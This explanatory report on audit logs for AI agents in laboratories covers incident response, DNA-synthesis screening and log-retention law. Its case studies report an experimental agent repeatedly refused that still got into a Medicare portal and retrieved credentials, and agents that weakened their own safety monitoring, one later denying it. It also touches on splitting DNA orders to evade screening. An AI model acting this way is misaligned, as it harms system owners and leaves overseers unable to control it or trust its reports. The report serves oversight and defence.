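When it is unclear whether a prompt must be kept, keeping it is usually safer, because the company can later explain why a stored prompt was unimportant but can't recover a deleted one.

Most academic research falls outside these rules. Both European drafts apply only to the manufacture of medicines and their active ingredients, and Part 11 does not cover a laboratory if no FDA regulation requires its records. The Toronto group was making a dye and the Brookhaven team was studying films of nanoparticles, so neither had a regulator to satisfy.

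A university project can still come under the rules because of its purpose, for example if it makes a cell therapy for patients, tests batches for a drug company or runs a clinical trial. Safety studies in animals come under a separate system called good laboratory practice. The OECD's 2021 guidance for such studies, quoted in slides by the Danish Medicines Agency (2024), requires an audit trail that links every change to a person, a time and a reason. The same agent on the same instrument could therefore be exempt when it ranks reaction mixtures for a doctoral thesis but regulated when it measures samples from a safety study. A shared facility would find it simpler to log all work to the stricter standard than to rely on someone remembering to change the settings between projects.

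## What logs contributed to incident investigations and disputes

The FDA will inspect few research laboratories, but any laboratory that uses an agent may have to investigate an accident or defend a result. It then has to use the audit trail to answer questions that nobody chose in advance, sometimes within hours.

### Incident response, step by step

An incident response has six steps: detecting the incident, containing it, determining its scope, finding its cause, notifying others and recovering. These steps overlap in practice, since staff may have to warn others before they know the cause. If a record is missing at any step, it is safest to assume the worst case consistent with the remaining evidence.

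| Step | Event records needed | Assumption if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Refusals, errors, effects, unusual numbers of calls | The trouble began just after the last date on which someone checked the system |
| Containment | Tokens still valid, queued jobs, approvals in force | The agent can still use every credential it could reach |
| Scope | Each query and tool call, with its arguments and result | The agent read or changed everything its account could reach |
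| Cause | Prompts, retrieved text, configuration versions, proposed and executed commands | Any component may be at fault, so none is safe to restart |
| Notification | The owner of each affected system or dataset, and the time staff learned of the problem | Everyone whose data were within reach needs a warning |
| Recovery | Old and new values, file versions, backup times | Everything since the last verified copy is suspect |

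Suppose a chemist asks an agent on Friday afternoon to remove duplicate measurements from the experiment database, and on Monday a colleague cannot find 12 of her results. An alarm for any session that deletes more than ten records would have caught the problem on Friday. Without one, the lab finds out only if someone notices that her data is gone.

The laboratory turns off the agent, cancels its tokens and clears its queue to contain the damage. It should copy the logs before restarting anything, because restarting can erase records held only in memory. It should also ask the model provider to keep its copies of the calls, which the provider may otherwise delete on a schedule.

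The investigator then searches for every deletion from the agent's account, not only the 12 that the colleague noticed. The log lists 38, spread over three projects. If it had recorded the calls to the deletion tool without their arguments, she would have to treat every measurement in the database as possibly affected. The prompt and the agent's queries indicate that the agent deleted the measurements because it had counted repeat injections of the same well as duplicates. The owners of all three projects need to know, including two who haven't noticed any missing data.

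To undo the agent's deletions correctly, the laboratory needs the log as well as the backup. Thursday night's backup holds 1,000 measurements, the instrument has added 25 since then, and the database now holds 985. Restoring the whole backup would erase the 25 new measurements. Comparing the database with the backup shows that 40 old measurements are missing (1,000 + 25 − 985), but the agent deleted only 38 of them. A technician had deliberately removed the other two because their vials leaked. With the log, the laboratory can restore only the 38 and finish with 1,023 measurements. Without it, the laboratory would also restore the two bad results. Recovery also requires that the agent's account cannot delete the backup.

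An investigator can infer from a log that something did not happen only if the log would have recorded it. For example, finding no record that an agent opened a patient file provides almost no reassurance if the log covers only changes to files rather than every file access.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without authorisation, and the government did not learn of it until September. This case and the other security incidents below happened outside laboratories, but they show what investigators could learn when one organisation held the agent's logs and another owned the system it entered. A shared X-ray facility would face the same division if a visiting group brought its own agent.

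OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's account, relayed in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, then got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

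Most of the dates below come from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets these out in order. The dates of the alert to the signals directorate and the first request for details come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on reporting by the Guardian.

| Date in Australia | Event |
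|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| July | After a separate incident, OpenAI begins to review earlier runs |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
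| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and alerts the national signals directorate |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |

OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing old runs, so it must have had useful records from the start, but for up to 54 days nobody noticed what they contained. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs and began only after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained that intrusion itself. Hugging Face's monitoring therefore led indirectly to the discovery of the Medicare access.

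An alarm triggered by repeated refusals might have stopped the agent's run before it succeeded. Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had also refused the agent's requests repeatedly before it found a way round. Such an alarm would be easier to operate in a laboratory than across billions of runs, because a person can review far fewer records. A person could easily have read all 12 refusals in the Toronto campaign.

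### How the account of the breach changed

In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Its public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. Gibson reports that the statement also said the model had run commands on the Medicare service, written files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. It still said that the model had not accessed individual patient records.

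The correction about credentials matters for containment because a stolen credential stays useful until someone replaces it. An agency that believed the email would have had no reason to change its passwords for another 18 days. Replacing them at once would have been a small inconvenience by comparison. When an organisation reports that it found no evidence of something, the notice should list the logs it searched, the period they cover and any known gaps, so that the recipient can decide whether to rely on the finding.

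The review also widened the scope from one Australian website to four. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and the configuration of a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. Even a perfect log of an agent's actions can leave this question open, because the investigator also needs the access rules in force at the time, which perhaps only the system's owner has.

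Outsiders had the same difficulty investigating the Medicare portal incident. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September. Reporters and security researchers had to work from archived copies of the website's code. These showed that the site directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password, so the agent might not have needed to hack anything. The files it wrote might have been chart images of a kind the portal had long generated automatically.

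OpenAI's statement three days later mentioned commands and credentials, which makes such an innocent explanation less likely. The archived code could show only what any visitor was able to do. A time-ordered log of the agent's requests and the server's replies would have shown the agent's actual actions and might have settled the dispute quickly.

Outside records did help in another part of the investigation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from urlquery.net to identify agents probing the Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases already under review. A laboratory's network provider, or the facility that hosts its instrument, may hold similar records that neither the agent nor its operator can edit.

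### Delays in telling the owner

OpenAI documented the access at least 29 days before it told Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had planned to wait until it could send the agencies a full report, but later accepted that it should have shared its early results. In October the company told a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

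The government also lost time, as the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the email until nine days after it arrived. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the prime minister's department, judged the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident processes work well for malicious attacks but did not suit this new kind of incident.

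A laboratory's audit trail should include a named contact for every outside database and instrument that the AI agent can reach. If something goes wrong, staff should record when they sent a warning and when a person acknowledged it, because an unread email does not protect anyone. The first message can be short, but it should separate what investigators have established from the logs from what they are still checking.

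An agent may also interfere with the records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied having done so. Logging must therefore run outside the agent's control. The denial is another reason not to substitute an agent's account of an incident for the log.

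### The CRISPR-like discovery

Reviewers use audit trails to answer different questions in scientific disputes, because there may have been no accident or broken rule. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported this in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

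Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

The similarity alone is weak evidence that the Copenhagen work influenced the discovery, since two groups searching for the same kind of enzyme may find the same one. The work could have influenced the discovery in several ways, each of which would leave evidence in a different place.

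| Possible influence | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| Training on the Copenhagen conversations | The list of training data, its cut-off date, and the dates of the conversations |
| Staff reading the conversations | Logs of every time someone opened or exported them |
| The agents receiving the material during the search | The full prompts, retrieved documents and shared notes of all the agents |
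| People steering the search | Every instruction from the scientists, in order, including any given before the run |
| No influence | A trace from the database queries to the chosen enzyme, with the candidates that the agents rejected |

Checking the dates would be quick. If the Copenhagen team first shared its work after Anthropic had finalized the model's training data, training could not be the explanation. Searching the agents' prompts for the team's distinctive DNA sequences would be almost as simple, but it would miss a hint in ordinary words. The access logs would be useful only if they recorded reads as well as edits, and the agent-specific log formats compared earlier do not require reads to be recorded.

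Mestre's preferred explanation depends on what the scientists told the agents to do. If their first prompt asked for any unusual enzyme and the agents narrowed the search themselves, that would support Anthropic's description of the work. If a scientist had told the agents which family of genes to examine, the discovery would owe more to that scientist, whether or not anyone had seen the Copenhagen work. The prompts would not show where the scientist got the idea, which might have come from a published paper or from a conference conversation that no log would include.

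The two sides could also need different records. The Copenhagen team would have to show what it knew and when, and dated notebook entries or a time-stamped hash of a draft would be good evidence of that. Anthropic would have to show that nobody on its biology team had opened the conversations. This is harder because, as Zhao's argument implies, a log with no record of such access would support the claim only if the log was complete. Both sides' records contain unpublished science, so an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality would be a better reader than either party.

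### The A-Lab materials

The dispute at Berkeley's A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for making inorganic materials, was over whether materials the laboratory had reported as new were actually new, and corrections followed. Yin and colleagues want claims linked to their evidence for disputes like this, because a claim can be false even when the furnace and the robot carry out every command correctly.

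Calling a material new means claiming that the sample contains a certain compound and that nobody has reported that compound before. The usual evidence for the compound's identity is X-ray diffraction, in which the angles and strengths of the scattered rays depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares the measured pattern with patterns calculated for candidate structures and picks a good match, but two structures can have very similar patterns. For example, in an ordered compound, two metals occupy separate, regular positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. If the two metals scatter X-rays about equally, a known disordered compound may fit the measurements almost as well as a predicted ordered one.

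An audit trail that kept only the winning match would hide this problem, so the trail should also include the raw diffraction file, the other candidates, their scores and the fit settings. A critic could then repeat the analysis with a candidate the software never considered. The raw file is more useful in this kind of dispute than the agent's written reasoning, because an expert can reanalyse it without trusting the agent.

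A laboratory's claim that nobody had reported a compound before depends on where it looked. The audit log should record which reference databases the laboratory searched, their versions, the date of the search, and the rule for treating two entries as the same compound. Suppose a laboratory searches a database in January and finds nothing, then a curator adds a ten-year-old paper on the compound in March. The compound was not new, even though the laboratory searched honestly. If the log dates the search, the laboratory can explain in a correction that the database did not yet include the paper.

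The audit trail should also include the correction, linked to the original claim and any later work that relied on it. An agent that learns from earlier experiments may have chosen its next recipes assuming that the first material was a success. Correcting the published paper does not undo those choices, so someone has to follow the links and decide which experiments to reconsider.

### How far to trust case reports

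Public cases are a selective sample. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, until Reuters had written about it. Journalists may have missed others. Incidents that staff stopped within minutes with the help of logs are especially unlikely to become news, so public cases may make audit trails look less useful than they are. Public cases could also make audit trails look more useful than they are, because an organisation with no logs may never discover that it had an incident.

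The party involved in an incident often writes the main account of it. That party usually knows the most, but it also has a reputation and perhaps a legal position to protect. The company's email about the Medicare portal and its statement 18 days later gave different answers about credentials. Outside readers could not check whether the second answer was complete because they had no logs.

The consultancy Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praises the depth and clarity of a technical report by the UK AI Security Institute on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests. Such a detailed report lets readers follow the investigators' reasoning, though the institute was describing its own incident.

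Compulsory reporting would make the sample less selective. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but they do not yet create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Even a compulsory report would be the company's own summary unless the rules also required the company to preserve the logs and let an outside investigator read them.

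## Query and order records in screening for biological misuse

Unlike an incident investigator, who usually knows that something has gone wrong, a company that screens for biological misuse has to decide whether to trust a customer before anything has happened. It often has to do so after seeing only a small part of the customer's work.

Suppose a customer asks an AI service to explain published methods, designs proteins with a biological model (an AI model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences), orders DNA from two suppliers and pays a remotely operated laboratory to run tests. Many legitimate researchers do the same. Each organisation sees one or two ordinary requests and has no reason, from its own records, to refuse them.

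Combining the records might reveal discrepancies and patterns that are not visible in each record alone. The customer may have told a DNA supplier that the project was about industrial enzymes and the laboratory that it was about vaccines. The customer may have placed an order with a second supplier the day after the first refused it. A series of individually harmless queries may together cover a project that the customer's stated purpose does not explain.

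Finding such a pattern requires linking the records by customer, material and time. Linking by customer is difficult if a person uses a different email address for each service, or if an agent places orders in its laboratory's name. Linking by material works when the same sequence appears in a design query and a later order. The times show, for example, whether an order came before or after a refusal.

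A suspicious pattern is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove bad intent. A laboratory's purchasing agent might split an order between two suppliers because each is cheaper for part of it, and to an outsider this would look like an attempt to avoid screening. The laboratory's audit trail could settle the matter quickly if it contained the quotes the agent compared and the approval for the purchase.

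### Records in three places

| | AI services and restricted biological models | DNA suppliers | Remotely operated laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details available | Account and payment details; for a restricted model, also the user's institution and purpose if the developer asks | Verified identity, delivery address | The contracting organisation and the user of the account |
| Request details available | Prompts, uploaded sequences, outputs, refusals | Sequence, screening result, correspondence with the customer | Protocol, samples received, materials bought, instrument runs, results |
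| Who can review them | Automated classifiers and the company's staff | Screening software and the supplier's staff; federal authorities for flagged orders under the new US policy | The laboratory's staff |
| How long they last | Depends on each company's policy and contracts | At least eight years under the new US policy | Depends on the contract and any rules that cover the work |

Only DNA suppliers have anything close to a common rule for keeping records. An investigator who finds a suspicious order three years after it was placed may therefore be unable to recover the prompts that preceded it.

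A developer that restricts a biological model to approved users can link each query to a named person and withdraw that person's access. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. If an approved user downloads the model, the developer receives no record of later queries.

A watermark could connect a model's output to a later DNA order even without a shared customer name. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the nonprofit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a proof of concept called SynthID Bio. Developed by Google DeepMind, it marks AI-generated protein sequences without degrading their function. A supplier that detected the mark would know the design came from a participating model. The supplier could conclude little from the absence of a mark, because natural proteins and designs from other models would not have one.

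Remote laboratories have received less attention. The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio is only now starting a programme on services such as contract research organisations and automated laboratories (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These laboratories could hold unusually good evidence because they know both what a customer bought and what the customer did with it.

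If a remote laboratory orders DNA for a client, the supplier may record only the laboratory's name. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends checking the legitimacy of each recipient of a sequence of concern, including end users, and recommends that all parties keep records of transfers. A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A remote laboratory should therefore store the supplier's order number with the client's project and pass on the client's identity when the supplier needs it.

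### The new US policy

Private companies developed the first screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In 2024 the White House made screening by suppliers a condition of federal research funding, but relied mostly on the suppliers' own statements that they complied.

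On 5 November 2026 it replaced that framework with a stricter policy known as NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The duties take effect in phases and will apply in full from October 2027. The main steps for an order, as set out in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, are these:

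1. The supplier verifies the customer.
2. It sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units, or "letters", of DNA and RNA) to a screener that NIST has tested.
3. The screener compares the order with sequences of concern and reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
4. The supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
5. It keeps the screening records and its interactions with the customer for at least eight years.

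A new benchtop machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

These duties are conditions of funding. A researcher can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. A university that lets agents order DNA should therefore have software check the supplier against the government's public list before the order goes out, and log the date of the list it used.

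Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no such duty. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but the policy does not require it to. NIST's work also depends on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy as saying that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

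### Legislation and the position abroad

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on screening orders and verifying customers. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. The introduced text does not say how long suppliers must keep their records, so the department would have to set that period in its rules, if it could.

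PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August. A third bill has advanced further but would do less. The House passed H.R. 3029, *An Act To amend the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2026), on 20 July. The bill supports voluntary standards "without regulation", according to the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

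| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who has a binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Issued; taking effect in phases | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Introduced, not enacted | Nobody yet |
| H.R. 3029 | Passed by the House, not enacted | Nobody, since the standards would be voluntary |
| US health department guidance | Parts remain until NSTM-6 is fully in effect | Nobody |
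| UK screening guidance | Issued in October 2024 | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 | Nobody yet |

The UK guidance makes voluntary recommendations to suppliers and customers. The EU proposal would make screening a legal duty, but only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Elsewhere, many suppliers have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026, *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the remedy is partly commercial, since foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements to keep access to the US market.

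Several large DNA suppliers want a binding law. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. They have a commercial reason as well as a safety one, because suppliers that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter in June, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories argue that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that someone can trace their orders. This is plausible but hard to measure because no one can count the people who were deterred, just as inspectors cannot count the drug analysts whom an audit trail deterred.

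### Detection and false alarms

There appear to be few published results on how well linked records detect misuse, or on alerts shared between suppliers. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030, but they give no current figure. NIST's planned tests could provide one. S. 3741 would require an annual report on how many suppliers had passed verification. That number is easier to collect, but it would not measure how many dangerous orders those suppliers would catch.

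Publishing the results for each supplier would also make it easier for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Monrad and colleagues want enough uncertainty to make this difficult. Publishing only overall rates and giving each supplier its own results privately would avoid most of this risk.

False alarms matter because nearly all customers are legitimate. Suppose that 10 customers in 100,000 have a harmful project, and that an alarm at an AI service catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Staff would have to investigate about 1,009 people to find nine. Now suppose that DNA suppliers have an equally good alarm, and that staff investigate only people who trigger both:

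```
harmful projects found:  10 × 0.9 × 0.9       ≈ 8
false alarms:            99,990 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10
```

Linking the records would miss one more harmful project but cut the number of investigations from about 1,009 to 18. This assumes that the two alarms' errors are independent, which they probably would not be. A vaccine researcher may trigger both alarms for the same innocent reason. If half of the people wrongly flagged by the first alarm also triggered the second, there would be about 500 false alarms instead of 10.

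The calculation uses invented rates, but it suggests which records are worth linking. Two alarms triggered by the same sequence provide little more information than one. Linking a sequence alert to a false delivery address, for example, is more informative because legitimate work rarely explains both.

### Open models and divided orders

One objection to relying on query logs is that anyone can download an open model and run it privately. No AI company then has a log of the prompts, and the user can delete any local log. Better logging at commercial services cannot fix this, and strict monitoring there may push some users towards open models.

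A common and good argument for putting the strictest duties on physical services is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. The user still needs physical materials, and suppliers and laboratories can keep records of those whatever model produced the design. The argument is weaker where someone can avoid those services too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted by 王, points out that people can alter DNA without having it synthesised from scratch, and that the new US rules cover only newly sold benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

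Splitting orders among suppliers is a more direct way around the records. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also quoted by 王, warns that someone could order many short pieces from different companies and join them later. The policy would not require screening for pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Monrad and colleagues say that new assembly techniques have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

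Suppliers could screen shorter pieces, but false alarms would rise because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. They could also compare orders. Suppose a list entry has ten parts and each supplier's software raises an alert when one customer orders six of them. If three suppliers receive orders for four, three and three different parts, none of their systems raises an alert. A shared service would have records of all ten parts and could ask the suppliers whether the orders came from one customer or from three unrelated groups studying the same gene.

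S. 3741 would require suppliers to be able to send information to such a service, run by the Commerce Department or an independent organisation. The requirement covers orders for "potential sequences of concern", so its value would depend on how short a sequence could be and still count as one under the department's rules. Under NSTM-6, federal authorities receive reports of flagged orders. These reports could help them connect two suspicious orders, but not orders that looked harmless to every screener.

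### Screening without revealing the research

Companies have good reason to worry about pooling these records. A list of a drug company's DNA orders could reveal its next product, and its questions to an AI service could reveal even more. A central database of everyone's orders would also attract thieves. S. 3741 would exempt customer information in these submissions from public-records requests, but the exemption would not prevent hacking.

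Cryptography can let a supplier check an order without showing it to the screening service. Adding a secret key held only by the screening service is better than using ordinary hashes, which an intruder could match by guessing likely sequences, as with the hashed well numbers in an agent's log. In the formulas below, x is a piece of the ordered sequence, H turns it into a number-like value suited to this arithmetic, r is a random number chosen by the supplier, and k is the service's key.

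```
supplier sends:     a = H(x)^r
service returns:    b = a^k
supplier computes:  b^(1/r) = H(x)^k
```

The random number hides the sequence from the service, and the supplier later removes the number without learning the key. The supplier then compares the result with a list of dangerous sequences that the service has encoded with the same key. A match shows that the order contains a listed sequence. Someone who stole the encoded list could not test guesses against it without asking the service to encode each one, and the service could limit the number of requests. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to found, uses this kind of method with the key divided among several servers.

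The same codes could help detect split orders. Suppliers would send the shared service only the codes that matched, with the date and a case number, and withhold the customer's name until several matches pointed to the same list entry. The service would receive no information about most harmless orders.

This privacy makes altered sequences harder to detect. A sequence that differs by one letter produces a different code, so the list must also include expected variants. Software that can read the whole order can look for looser similarities, including in the AI-designed sequences that Monrad and colleagues think many current screening methods may miss. Privacy also has to end when a match needs an explanation, because a person must then see the order and speak to the customer.

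Exact codes are of little use for prompts because people can ask the same question in many different ways. An AI service could instead screen prompts on its own computers and share only an alert containing a verified customer identifier, a broad category and a date. A DNA supplier that received an alert could look more closely at that customer's next order without reading any of the customer's research. The supplier could not check the AI service's judgement, so the service would need to keep the prompts long enough for the customer to challenge the alert.

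## How long to keep logs, and who may read them

How long a lab needs to keep its logs depends on how late a problem can surface, which in research can be years. Suppose another group tries the recipe from well A7 in 2029 and gets a poor yield. The chemist can trace the mistake only if she still has the injection volumes from 2026.

Keeping logs longer also increases risk. Prompts describe unpublished ideas, so a thief who copies the log could get three years of them instead of three months. Prompts also reveal when each person worked and what they did not know. A court can order a laboratory to hand over any records it still has, which would not include those it deleted on schedule before any dispute began.

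A single retention period for the whole log is a poor compromise because records differ in both usefulness and sensitivity. An injection volume stays useful for a decade and isn't sensitive, while a typed prompt may lose most of its value within two years but remain as sensitive as the day it was typed.

### Which laboratory systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events should help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It does not mention prompts, tool calls or approvals, so a log might comply and still omit most of what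 someone investigating an agent needs.

Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system, and Article 26(6) covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the privacy association IAPP note that other laws can change the minimum. Article 19 specifically mentions data-protection law.

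An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or its role in a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Annex I lists the product laws. A system is high-risk under these laws if the product needs an outside assessment and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it.

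| System in an EU laboratory | High-risk? | Logging duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses wells and ranks reaction mixtures | Almost certainly not | No duty |
| AI that interprets patient samples, sold as a diagnostic device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that stops a robot arm when a person comes near | Possibly | By 2 August 2028, under machinery law |
| AI that evaluates staff from their prompts and approvals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

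These dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It delayed the duties by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I. It also moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and required the European Commission to add matching requirements, including those on logs, to the machinery rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time. For most laboratories, delay does seem to be the main effect.

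The amendment also clarifies what counts as a safety component. Software that only assists users, automates work or improves performance has no safety function, which would exclude most laboratory agents. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, so an agent that controls a heater could qualify if it is part of a product that Annex I covers.

The Act applies to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Laboratories may replace an agent's language model several times a year, and an older system could come under the Act if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

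Article 2(6) separately exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The July amendment did not change this exemption. A research group's own agent for planning experiments would probably qualify. A commercial product that a hospital also uses for diagnosis would not, even when a researcher is using it, because research is not its only purpose.

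### The GDPR's limit on personal data

Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so the laboratory has to choose one and be able to justify it. The amended AI Act leaves this rule in place.

A log that identifies a chemist only as C1 still contains personal data as long as the laboratory can look up her name. The chance that the log might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep it. A much better reason is that other groups may challenge a result for ten years after publication, but this justifies keeping only the records behind the result, not the time she took to approve each request.

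The GDPR allows longer storage when an organisation will use the data solely for research, archiving in the public interest or statistics, and has safeguards such as pseudonyms. A laboratory could rely on this for the scientific record of a run. It would have more trouble doing so if it also used the log in disciplinary cases, because research would then not be the sole purpose.

### What the AI providers keep

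Most laboratories use a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers. The provider may keep its own copy of what passes through.

By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some features also save their working data, which OpenAI's agent service keeps until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can get zero data retention. OpenAI then leaves their content out of the monitoring logs, and most eligible features do not store it. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

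Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversations by default for most models. In an older help page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days, so a laboratory should not count on either immediate deletion or a 30-day copy. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. Questions about toxins or pathogens seem more likely than most to trigger a flag, so Anthropic could keep a laboratory's most sensitive prompts the longest.

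Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets stricter terms for the company's most capable models, with a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2. The company says it needs this because some misuse is visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. Willing (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that business customers had objected. Despite the headline, 30 days is still the default. Eligible customers can get zero retention for the Fable models for a limited time, while Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

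How long Google keeps prompts and output depends partly on how a laboratory buys access. Google's *Additional usage policies* sets a 55-day retention period for prompts, context and output sent through the Gemini API. On its cloud platform, Google may store suspicious prompts to its ordinary models for up to 90 days, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Approved Gemini API projects can have zero retention, which means Google removes the content and identifying details before it writes the log. However, if an agent uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the prompts and output for 30 days, and the customer cannot turn off this storage.

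The table compares these terms with the periods set by law. A laboratory accepts some duties along with its funding, such as those under US grant rules (2 CFR 200.334).

| Rule or service | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | Data that identify a person | As long as the purpose requires |
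| US drug rule, Part 11 | Audit trails | At least as long as the underlying record |
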